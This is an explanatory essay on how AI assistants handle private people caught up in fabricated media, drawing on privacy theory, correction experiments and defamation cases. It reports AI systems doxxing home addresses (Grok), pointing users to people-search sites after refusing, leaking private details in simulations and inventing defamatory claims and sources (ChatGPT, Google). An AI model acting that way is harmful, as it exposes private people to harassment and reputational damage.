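The theory is less helpful where people disagree about the norms, as newsrooms did about naming her. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2007) also concedes that a theory based on existing practice is somewhat conservative, and she treats a broken norm as a warning sign rather than proof of wrongdoing. The case for withholding Sanchi's name therefore rests mostly on the balance of benefit and risk, which would be the same even if every newspaper had named her.

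Language models do not reliably distinguish between these recipients. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with recipients who had no right to it.

### The name is already public

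Since some newspapers printed Sanchi's name, one could argue that an assistant protects nobody by withholding it. Nissenbaum answers a similar argument about road tolls. Drivers at a toll plaza are in plain view, but a collector who takes cash doesn't know who they are and soon forgets the car. An electronic tag creates a permanent record that links the trip to the driver's past payments and that many other people may be able to see.

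*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) makes much the same point about home addresses. To find someone's address in paper records, you have to know roughly where they live and visit a government office. A data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, will sell the address to anyone who has that person's name and a few dollars.

An assistant can make such information even easier to find. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes a test in which Grok received the names of 33 private people and gave correct current home addresses for ten. In a dozen other cases it returned details of the wrong people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. Grok's information probably came from databases that were already online. These are cluttered and hard to use, but Grok sorted through them and cross-checked the results for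 the user.

Most people don't seem to think public information is free for any use. Martin and Nissenbaum, in *Privacy of Public Data*, asked people to rate scenarios involving facts from government records, such as marital status and property ownership. Respondents' judgements depended partly on who sent the information, who received it and whom it was about. The survey measured attitudes to public records, so it can't settle what an assistant should do with a name from a news report, but it counts against treating information as free to use just because it is public.

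The objection holds for a determined searcher, who will find Sanchi's name without the assistant's help. But most people who ask an assistant about the influencer are probably just curious, and many will look no further than its answer.

### Explaining the hoax

If a user asks whether the influencer was real, an assistant can answer fully without identifying anyone:

> No, she didn't exist. Police in Assam say a man made the account with AI, using photographs of a real woman who knew nothing about it. They arrested him in July 2025. In June 2026 he was on bail and the trial had not begun.

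It can then explain how face-swapping works, how the account made money or why the case has been slow. The Pulitzer Center's *Following the Money* (2026) describes how its reporters drew a line "between naming and enabling" when they mapped the wider trade in such images. They showed what kinds of companies were involved and how they were connected, but left out the links and invitation codes that would have let readers use the services.

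The BBC found social media full of the account's pictures after the original had gone, so anyone who has the account's name can also find copies. An assistant doesn't need to repeat the name, since a user who already knows it will type it. The assistant should also choose its links carefully, because a headline containing Sanchi's real name would reveal it even if the answer leaves it out.

Some users will supply a woman's name and ask whether she is the one in the pictures. If the assistant said "no" to every wrong name and declined to answer only for the right one, declining would give Sanchi away. It needs the same answer for every name:

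> The influencer wasn't real, and police say the woman whose face appears in the pictures knew nothing about them. I won't confirm or rule out any guess about who she is.

This is hard on a woman whom people have wrongly identified, because the assistant won't tell them they have the wrong person, although it would for the Missouri gun-shop owner. It does at least contradict the rumour that she was the influencer.

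If a user gives Sanchi's real name and asks only, "Tell me about her", the assistant should not mention the account, even in the first weeks, because that would confirm whose face was in the pictures. In the Talarico case, by contrast, an early mention could help the Texas man by correcting people who thought he had made an accusation.

### Refusing to find her or the pictures

A user who asks for Sanchi's name or address may only want to send her a kind message. The assistant can't check this, and the same details would help someone who wanted to harass her. *Profiling for Pennies* includes a set of instructions telling a model to refuse such requests briefly, give a reason and offer a safe alternative, which would produce something like this:

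> I won't help identify or find her. She is a private person, and being found could expose her to more harassment. I can explain how the account worked or where the court case stands.

Whatever the assistant offers instead must not help the user identify her. When Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT for someone's home address, both refused. He then asked where else he could find it, and Gemini named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described such sites in general terms, then listed ten when he asked for them. An assistant that withheld Sanchi's name but told the user which newspapers had printed it would make the same mistake.

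Descriptive details can also identify her. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) asked models to identify real people from invented interviews based on public facts about them. Instructions to protect privacy cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But 58% of the responses that withheld a name still included distinguishing details about the person, and in 37% the model had already come across the name while searching. An assistant should therefore decline before searching and leave out details such as her town and education.

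Requests for the pictures need a refusal too:

> I won't help find those pictures. They use a real woman's face without her consent. If you have come across copies, you can report them to the site that hosts them.

Users who say they want to check whether the pictures are fake can learn that from the police account without seeing them.

### When the woman herself asks for help

Sanchi might also be the one asking, or another woman who has just found her own face on such an account. The assistant can't verify who she is, but it can safely give most of the useful advice to anyone. To a user in India it could say:

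> I'm sorry this is happening to you. I suggest saving the links, dates and screenshots first, then reporting each post to the platform as intimate imagery made without your consent. Indian rules require platforms to remove it within two hours of a complaint, though enforcement is weak. If you complain to the police online, it's best to take a copy to a police station as well. The helpline Meri Trustline supports people facing online abuse. I can help you write the complaint, and you don't need to show me the pictures.

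The advice about the police station comes from a Mumbai lawyer, who told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that complaints on the national cybercrime website rarely prompt a follow-up. Only 2.43% of India's cybercrime complaints in 2024 became formal police cases. The two-hour rule dates from February 2026 and has little effect on content hosted on servers abroad. If news reports have named her, she can also ask a court to order their removal, though a lawyer warned the BBC that it is hard to remove every trace from the internet.

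She might reasonably ask the assistant for a list of every page that shows the pictures, so that she can report them. A stalker could send the same request and claim to be her. The assistant should decline to compile the list, even though this will sometimes deny a real victim something she needs. It should help her report the links she already has and suggest that she ask the helpline about finding the rest.

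## Experiments on what a correction leaves behind

A correction can convince people that an accusation is false without fully restoring their opinion of the person accused. Psychologists have measured this lingering damage, mostly in experiments with invented politicians and crimes. Their results bear on whether an assistant should mention a fake that the user hasn't brought up and how it should word a correction.

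### Headlines that ask or deny

*Incrimination through innuendo*, published in 1981 by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues, tested whether a headline can damage someone without accusing them. Participants read headlines about supposed political candidates and then rated the candidates. Each headline was an assertion that the candidate was linked to wrongdoing, a question about such a link, a denial of it, or a harmless report. Kapferer notes in *Denials* that innuendo persuades people less than a direct accusation but still leaves a bad impression, even when it comes from a source with little credibility.

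The denials most closely resemble an unprompted mention, because the readers had not heard the accusation before. But a headline is a very poor correction, because it gives no reason to believe the denial and doesn't explain where the accusation came from.

A question can harm the person it is about because people assume that whoever asks has a reason. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that observers treat a leading question as evidence for what it implies. An assistant checking which person a user means should therefore leave the accusation out of its question. "Do you mean the school administrator in Maryland?" is safer than "Do you mean the one people called a racist?"

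Denials may also weaken with time. *Hit or Myth* (Weigel, 2007) describes experiments by Ruth Mayo of the Hebrew University in which the "negation tag" on a denial wore off for many people. Someone who hears a man say "I did not harass her" may later forget the "not" and connect him with harassment.

Accusations that readers work out for themselves seem especially hard to remove. According to Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting*, Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza gave people a news story that either named a homeowner's son as the culprit or only described him as paying off gambling debts. They found the hint harder to correct than the direct statement. Listeners to the Pikesville recording drew a similar conclusion about the assistant principal from a first name alone, which is another reason to state in a correction that the conversation never took place.

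### Belief echoes

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept affecting people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it. Thorson calls these effects belief echoes. They appeared even when the correction was immediate, which is faster than most fact-checkers can respond.

*Wrong, But Still Right*, a column in the builders' magazine Pro Remodeler, describes one of Thorson's experimental designs. One group read no accusation against a politician, a second read an accusation, and a third read the accusation with a correction. The third group answered factual questions correctly, so they had accepted the correction, but according to the column they viewed the politician as negatively as the second group did. In her own summary, Thorson says only that the false information still shaped attitudes, so the correction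 may have repaired some of the damage.

An echo can arise automatically, as when disgust outlasts the belief that caused it, or through deliberate reasoning, as when someone decides there must have been some reason for the rumour. Thorson thinks the effect extends beyond politicians. After national television wrongly identified a man as the gunman in a 2017 mass shooting in Texas, she told The New York Times that misinformation can have "lingering effects on your attitudes" even if you believe the correction (Kamman 2017, *How Misinformation Can Persist*). That man was in the same position as the Missouri gun-shop owner, though her experiments didn't test a case like theirs.

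False praise can also hurt someone once it is corrected. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that discrediting positive information about a politician produced a "punishment effect", in which people held the discredited praise against him. If a fake news site credits a real man with a rescue, an assistant correcting the story should add that he never claimed credit, provided there is evidence for that.

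### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

The most direct evidence on fabricated media comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). The two University of Bristol psychologists asked whether people still rely on a video after learning that it is a deepfake.

In the first experiment, 175 Americans learned about John Carter, a fictional local official. In a 60-second clip that looked secretly filmed in a bar, Carter admitted to taking a bribe. Of the participants, 75 saw a face-swapped version, after a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short definition of the term. The other 100 saw a control version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from -3 ("definitely not") to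 +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The warned group averaged 0.87, compared with -0.40 for the control group. If the warned group had disregarded the fake completely, the two averages should have been similar. They differed by nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.96), which is large for a psychology experiment. When participants explained their ratings, 53% of the warned group said Carter was guilty and based this at least partly on the video, compared with 12% of the control group. The warned group also thought him less suitable for a public job.

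Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. Of the 75 people who received it, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake. Those 52 gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, and 28 of them cited what he said in the video.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added groups who saw the deepfake without a warning, groups who saw a real version with an actor as Carter, and a generic warning that merely told people deepfakes exist. The average guilt ratings were:

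| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged -0.29, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect and left about 37%.

The generic warning lowered the deepfake's ratings about as much, but it didn't make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It also made them less sure of Carter's guilt when the confession was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they encourage doubt about all video. An assistant that adds "remember that deepfakes are common" to an answer about the Bondi survivor's selfie would cast the same doubt on real evidence.

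In the third experiment, 223 British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Clark and Lewandowsky made the fake with generative AI this time, and the results were similar. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% relied on it to conclude that she had eaten a burger, compared with 56% of those who were warned. This experiment had no control group, so it can't show how people would have rated her without hearing the confession.

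The remaining effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Carter was a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, and some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility, though nothing in the participants' explanations suggested such confusion. The people who believed the warning were not a random group, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main comparison.

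The warning also said only that the video was fake. It did not say who had made the video or why, or that Carter was innocent. An assistant can often supply some of this information.

### A fake witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) replicated the main finding in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, using a design much closer to the Walz and Talarico videos. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent replication, but its samples were much larger, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments.

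Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman telling a podcast that she had recognised the driver as a local politician, who did not appear in the clip. Some of these viewers first saw a warning that the clip was a suspected deepfake and that its claims were probably untrue. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, accounting for about 13% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. But both warned and unwarned viewers rated him guiltier, on average, than participants who had only read about the hit-and-run.

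In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Attacking her credibility lowered the politician's guilt ratings, but even combined with the warning, it cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group that heard she was a doctor. Spearing and colleagues warn that such attacks can unjustly harm the person depicted. Calling Talarico's accuser a liar, for example, would harm the real former student.

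Other recent results are mixed. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a *Communication Research* study in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade political deepfakes planted false memories among 443 participants and sometimes cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, though they weren't consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people was more encouraging. The researchers debriefed participants and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories. In a debriefing, the people who made the fake can explain why they made it, which may be why it worked better than a one-line warning.

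### Filling the gap

Spearing and colleagues were somewhat surprised by their result, because corrections often erase false impressions of a person. They suggest that an accusation about a specific event is different. If the politician wasn't driving, readers no longer know who was, and may keep using the discredited answer because they have no other.

This explanation comes from an older kind of experiment, which Nyhan and Reifler (2021) describe in *Displacing misinformation about events*. Participants read about a fire in a warehouse where someone had carelessly stored flammable chemicals. Some were then told that there had been no chemicals. They could report this correctly and still blame the chemicals for the fire. Participants blamed the chemicals less when researchers offered arson as another cause.

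Nyhan and Reifler tried the same remedy on a damaged reputation. In October 2012, 1,000 Americans read short news items about a fictional state senator who had suddenly resigned. A control group learned only that he had resigned. The others also read items hinting that he had left because of a bribery investigation. Some of them then read his denial, backed by a letter from prosecutors saying that he was not under investigation. A final group read the denial, the letter and the real reason, which was that he was about to become a university president and couldn't yet announce it. Compared with the control group, the ratings changed as follows:

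| What people read | Opinion of him (6-point scale) | Belief that he broke the law (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Innuendo | -0.58 | +0.78 |
| Innuendo, denial and letter | -0.39 | +0.55 |
| Innuendo, denial, letter and real reason | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The denial repaired only about a third of the damage, although the evidence behind it was unusually strong. When the real reason was added, the senator's ratings no longer differed significantly from the control group's. In an analysis weighted to match the US population, his favourability was still 0.20 below the control group's, but this difference was not significant either. The prestigious new job may by itself have improved people's opinion of him, but it is less clear why it would make them think he was less likely to have taken bribes.

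How much of a gap a correction leaves depends on the fake. In Minneapolis a real agent had killed someone, so clearing the gun-shop owner left people wondering who had done it until the Star Tribune named the agent. In the Talarico case no abuse had happened, so only the video needed explaining. Saying who made it and why is the nearest equivalent to the senator's new job, though not an exact one. Spearing and colleagues recommend that researchers test several additions to warnings, including the maker's possible motive.

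### People who had never heard the falsehood

Except for the readers of Wegner's denials, the people in these experiments saw the accusation before or alongside the correction. An unprompted mention also reaches people who would otherwise never have heard the accusation. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested whether hearing it this way leaves them more misinformed.

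Ecker and colleagues chose 12 claims that few people knew, half of them false. Some participants saw only fact-checks, each of which repeated a claim and marked it true or false without explanation. A week later, these participants answered questions that depended on the claims without restating them, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores meant reasoning more in line with the falsehoods. The researchers compared them with people who had seen neither the claims nor the fact-checks.

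In the first experiment, with 371 people, the corrections backfired slightly. People who had seen the fact-checks scored 5.40 on the false claims, against 5.06 for those who had seen nothing. But the effect disappeared in the second experiment, with 939 people (4.99 against 5.01). In the third, with 408 people, the fact-checks reduced false reasoning (4.74 against 5.11). The corrections did no harm even when participants had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots while reading. Across the three experiments, the data were nearly ten times more likely if the corrections had no effect than if they had one.

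The second experiment also tested people right after they read the fact-checks, and they scored only 3.65. The benefit wore off within a week, so an assistant can't assume that a user who has read a correction still remembers it.

These results weaken the case for keeping quiet about the Pikesville recording when someone asks about the assistant principal. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 people asking about her had never heard of the recording, and Ecker and colleagues' findings suggest that a correction would lead few of them to believe it was real. But the claims in these experiments were trivia, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn, and the questions measured belief rather than liking. Wegner's denials lowered people's opinion of someone they had just read about. Those 70 people might believe the correction and still think slightly worse of her, which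 is a reason to keep the shorter answer as the default.

For the woman in Assam, the findings offer no reassurance at all, because the harm to her doesn't depend on anyone believing the images.

### Which wording helps

Communicators used to be told not to repeat a myth when correcting it. Ecker and colleagues cite two studies that suggest otherwise. In one, on flu vaccines, material that presented myths alongside facts reduced misconceptions most, and facts-only material reduced them least. In the other, a correction that repeated the falsehood worked better than one that avoided it, probably because readers noticed the conflict and revised their beliefs. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* concludes that repeating a myth once may help, but that unnecessary repetition is still best avoided.

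Less evidence supports the advice to put the fact first. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021), Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrections that put the fact and the myth in different orders. They found that the order mattered much less than whether people got the correct information. Putting the fact first still makes sense for an assistant, because some users read only the opening sentence.

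Suppose a user gives the name of the former Pikesville principal and asks, "Isn't he the one who went on that racist rant?" An assistant might reply:

> There is no evidence that he went on a racist rant. He has denied making racist remarks about students and staff, and the recording is believed to be a deepfake.

Each part of this is roughly defensible, but it is a poor correction. It repeats the accusation three times, and "no evidence" and "believed to be" understate what investigators found. It also relies on his denial and leaves the user wondering why the recording exists. This would be better:

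> Someone cloned his voice to make that recording, and he never said what is on it. Police and prosecutors concluded that the school's former athletic director was responsible. According to police, the athletic director wanted revenge because the principal was investigating a payment of school funds.

The first sentence states what did happen, so a user who later forgets the "never" may still remember that the principal's voice was cloned. The answer refers to the false remarks once and doesn't need to describe them, because the user just did. If the user hadn't mentioned the recording, the assistant would need to say briefly what it was.

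The other two sentences explain where the recording came from. They can do so only because the evidence against the athletic director is strong. Without such evidence, an assistant should never guess who made a fake. Nobody knows who made the fakes of the Bondi survivor, so an answer about him can explain only how they were made.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, only 22 of the 52 people who thought the video was fake mentioned the warning as a reason, while 32 pointed to something in the video itself. People seem reluctant to trust a warning on its own, so the assistant should also link to the police finding so that the user can check it.

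### From a survey to a private chat

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid, and spent a few minutes on a fictional person. A parent in Baltimore County may have heard the recording from three friends and spent months being angry about it, which probably makes a correction harder to accept. But the fictional setting resembles real cases involving private individuals more than those involving politicians. Viewers knew almost nothing about John Carter except the video, just as most people who look up the gun-shop owner know only the rumour.

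A chat also lets the user argue. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model responded to their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This suggests that an assistant can do better than a fixed warning when a user says, "But I heard his voice." The study doesn't show whether people would also think better of a person the theory had accused. Users who ask one question and leave would get little of the benefit.

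Average ratings can also miss the people who matter most to someone in the gun-shop owner's position. A correction might persuade almost everyone who reads it but make little difference to his life if the few it doesn't persuade are the ones sending him threats.

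## Court cases and complaints over false statements about people

When an assistant makes a false statement about someone, that person can sue the developer for defamation or, in Europe, complain to a data protection regulator. A defamation suit mainly seeks money for damage to a reputation. A regulator can order a company to correct or delete information even if nobody's reputation has suffered. Courts have only begun to apply either kind of law to software that writes a new answer for each user, and the early rulings differ.

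### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, defamation is mostly state law, and the details vary. A claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, publication, fault and harm. Telling one person other than the claimant counts as publication. Many states presume harm from certain accusations, such as those of a crime, and call these defamation per se. Tennessee doesn't presume harm, but a claimant there can rely on emotional distress, as Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

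The fault a claimant has to prove depends on whether they are a public figure. In most states, a private individual must show negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure must show "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite its name, actual malice has little to do with spite. A public figure must also prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

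Some people are public figures on one subject only. In 2001, Georgia's Court of Appeals ruled that Richard Jewell was one of them. Jewell was the security guard who found a bomb at the Atlanta Olympics and later became a suspect. He had given interviews about the park's safety that millions of people saw.

Most people tied to a fake would probably count as private figures. The Missouri gun-shop owner, for example, never joined a public debate about the Minneapolis shooting. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that a defendant can't create a defence by making the claimant notorious. Other people made the gun-shop owner notorious, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Jewell's case suggests that people who speak to reporters run some risk of being treated as public figures, though an interview given only to deny a rumour is a weaker reason to treat someone that way.

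If the statement concerns a public matter, even a private individual has to prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages. Someone who can show only negligence needs evidence of actual injury to recover damages.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American ruling on the merits of such a claim came from a Georgia trial court in May 2025. Two years earlier, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT did this accurately when he pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it only a link in a second conversation, it replied that it could not open documents online, but it produced a summary after he tried several more times. The summary said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its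 money. Walters had never been its treasurer, and nobody had accused him of anything.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relied heavily on the warnings shown to users. A line under the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use contained a similar notice. Riehl also had the real complaint and a press release about it, and he admitted that he knew the answer was false. OpenAI argued that no reasonable reader in his position would have taken it as fact. It also argued that Walters was a public figure and that none of its employees had known about the answer before Riehl read it.

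Walters argued in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) that OpenAI's repeated warnings to users showed it plainly knew it was circulating falsehoods. He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true. He also denied being a public figure on the relevant subject. He was well known for his views on guns, but the accusation was about embezzlement, and there had been no public controversy about that before ChatGPT made the false claim.

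Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, which means she decided the case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer as stating actual facts, given the warnings, ChatGPT's admission that it could not open the link, and what he already knew.
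- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. The judge also found that he was a public figure on this subject and had not shown actual malice.
- **Harm.** Walters testified that the answer had not damaged him. He had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

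Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* wrongly reports that the claim failed for lack of publication because Riehl did not pass the answer on. Publication was not one of the court's three grounds, and under the ordinary rule, showing the answer to Riehl was enough to count as publication.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because a developer could then never offer a language model, however careful it was. Her reasoning leaves room for a claimant who can identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a law professor points out a weakness in her reasoning, which is that a company as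 large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and so will nearly always meet it.

The first ground matters most for other cases, and it depends on Riehl being an unusual reader, who sat on the foundation's board and had the court papers in front of him. A stranger who asks about the gun-shop owner has nothing to compare the answer with. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used also had no internet access and told him so, while a current assistant often searches the web and lists its sources, which gives users more reason to trust it. Inforrm, a British media law blog, similarly wrote in July 2026 that as people come to rely on AI answers at work, it may become harder to say that no reasonable user takes them as fact.

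AEI, an American think tank, argues that the ruling rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. The ruling could equally reward a company for adding a warning instead of fixing a known error.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements that its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October that year. Among them were invented claims that he had committed sexual offences, had a criminal record, and took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true.

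In 2023, Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely linked Starbuck to a white supremacist. The suit uses those answers only as background evidence and seeks damages for the 22 later statements. Claims Journal, however, describes the case as one about Bard.

Google asked Judge Meghan Adams to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, and she refused on 24 July 2026. At that stage, a Delaware judge must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true, draw reasonable inferences in his favour, and ask whether he could conceivably win. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google defamed him.

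Google disputed publication, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about things they had read, and that one of them believed he had joined the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google responded that he was asking the court to trust a product that, by his own account, constantly produced lies about him. Adams let the figure stand because the system could have tracked its users and counted correctly. The number was much more likely invented, like the other false statements, since a chatbot normally can't look through other people's conversations. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might have trouble proving publication later.

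Google argued that its disclaimers stopped any reasonable reader from relying on the answers and showed that it had not acted with malice. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers yet, because the complaint did not mention one and nobody had shown which wording appeared to which users. She distinguished *Walters* because the judge there had ruled on a full record, including expert evidence. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike Georgia law as Google described it, does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

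Both sides accepted for the time being that Starbuck is a public figure, so he needed to allege actual malice. One of his allegations was that the AI had generated a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called this theory "sensational" but would not dismiss it before discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies this theory as the striking feature of the case. The alleged confession is weak evidence, as a model's account of its own design usually is.

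Starbuck's letters are stronger evidence, because Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and Google could have stopped them but chose not to, that would be evidence that it knew the statements were false. Starbuck will still have to prove the state of mind of particular people, because American law requires a claimant to "bring home" actual malice to whoever was responsible for the publication. It isn't obvious who that is for an AI product. Google said the letters had gone to lawyers rather than engineers, but Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the product's answers.

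She also noted that fabricated sources can support a finding of actual malice. This could apply to answers like Grok's reply about the Toronto banker, which credited CNN and The New York Times with reports they never published. But the doctrine would fit awkwardly, because it developed around journalists who knew they were inventing a source.

### Other claims against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading this. Its claim is more conventional than Walters's because it can point to readers who believed the statement and to money it lost, and he could do neither. The parties spent much of 2025 disputing whether the case belonged in state or federal court, and by the end of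 that year no judge had ruled on whether the summary was defamatory.

In Illinois, James Keene is suing over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene's story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which the authorities send him into a prison to befriend a suspected serial killer. The life sentence appears to belong to that man, so the AI Overviews seem to have made the same sort of mistake Copilot made about the German court reporter.

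In September 2026, a federal judge let part of Keene's case proceed and ruled that whether a disclaimer had appeared at all was a disputed fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a new complaint on 14 October. The complaint alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 but that its summaries still contained false claims about him in late September 2026. The more recent examples, which describe him as a "drug-dealing kingpin" and a gun dealer, are less extreme than the murder claims. Keene will have to prove actual malice because the court regards him as a limited public figure.

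Google's defence is much like OpenAI's. In a brief apparently filed in Keene's case, Google argued that the disclaimers stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's report, *Google* (2026). This argument seems harder to accept for a summary at the top of a search page than for a chatbot in 2023, since most people use a search engine to find facts.

A court in Munich has gone further than any of these American judges. Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Google did not correct the summaries after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, and it argued in court that the content was not its own. The court held that an AI Overview is Google's own content and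 doesn't have the protection that a list of search results has, as Tech Times explains in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### What American courts have left open

In the two American cases with detailed rulings, the judges applied ordinary defamation law to AI answers and created no special exemption or duty. It is settled that a public figure must prove actual malice, whatever technology produced the statement. Courts have not settled how much a disclaimer protects a developer. One trial court gave a disclaimer great weight on unusual facts, and judges in Delaware and Illinois have postponed the question.

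A bigger uncertainty is whether Section 230 covers generative AI. This 1996 federal law protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided, so a search engine is usually not liable for linking to a defamatory page. Ballard Spahr (2024), an American law firm, noted while *Walters* was under way that courts had not decided the question. These cases still haven't settled it, since Cason's three grounds did not include Section 230 and Adams did not discuss it.

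This question could matter more for fabricated media than for the falsehoods in *Walters* and *Starbuck*. ChatGPT alone made up the story that Walters was an embezzler, so OpenAI would have struggled to attribute it to someone else. The story Grok repeated about the Bondi rescuer came from the fake news site, so a developer could argue that its assistant was only passing on a third party's information. The counterargument is that the assistant chose the page, wrote its own sentences and stated the story as fact, which is close to how the Munich court saw AI Overviews.

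Fault is also harder to judge when the assistant repeats a falsehood from a source. A developer can plausibly say it was reasonable to rely on several news pages that agreed. That excuse is much weaker once a debunking is easy to find, and weaker still if the person has sent the debunking to the developer. Someone in the gun-shop owner's position would therefore do well to write to the developer, quote the false answer, attach the evidence and ask for a correction. The letter might get the answer fixed, and if not, it would help show fault.

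### Whether an accurate debunk can be defamatory

A developer might worry that even correcting a falsehood is risky, because the correction has to mention it. Under the republication rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, and naming the source is no defence. In *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph* (1964), the English judge Lord Devlin explained that a speaker can't escape liability by adding a phrase such as "I have been told that". So the sentence "A former student says Talarico abused him" repeats the accusation, and attributing it to the student does not make it safe.

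A debunk is different because the reader learns from it that the accusation is false. Courts look at what a publication conveys as a whole, and "a fabricated video falsely accuses Talarico of abuse" conveys that he is innocent. The statement is also true, and truth defeats a defamation claim. In the United States, the fair report privilege usually also protects a fair and accurate account of an official proceeding, and it should cover most summaries of a court record.

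The House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered an article much like a debunk in *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995). The *News of the World* had printed pictures of the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of pornographic models. A large headline suggested that the pictures showed the actors' characters. The text below explained that the pictures came from a computer game that used the actors' faces without their consent, and described the actors as victims.

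The actors accepted that nobody who read the whole article would think they had posed, but argued that people who looked only at the headline and pictures would, and that many people do just that. The Lords rejected this argument. In English defamation law, a publication has a single meaning, which is what an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from all of it. Lawyers call this taking the "bane" together with the "antidote". The actors therefore could not rely on what people who hadn't read the text would think.

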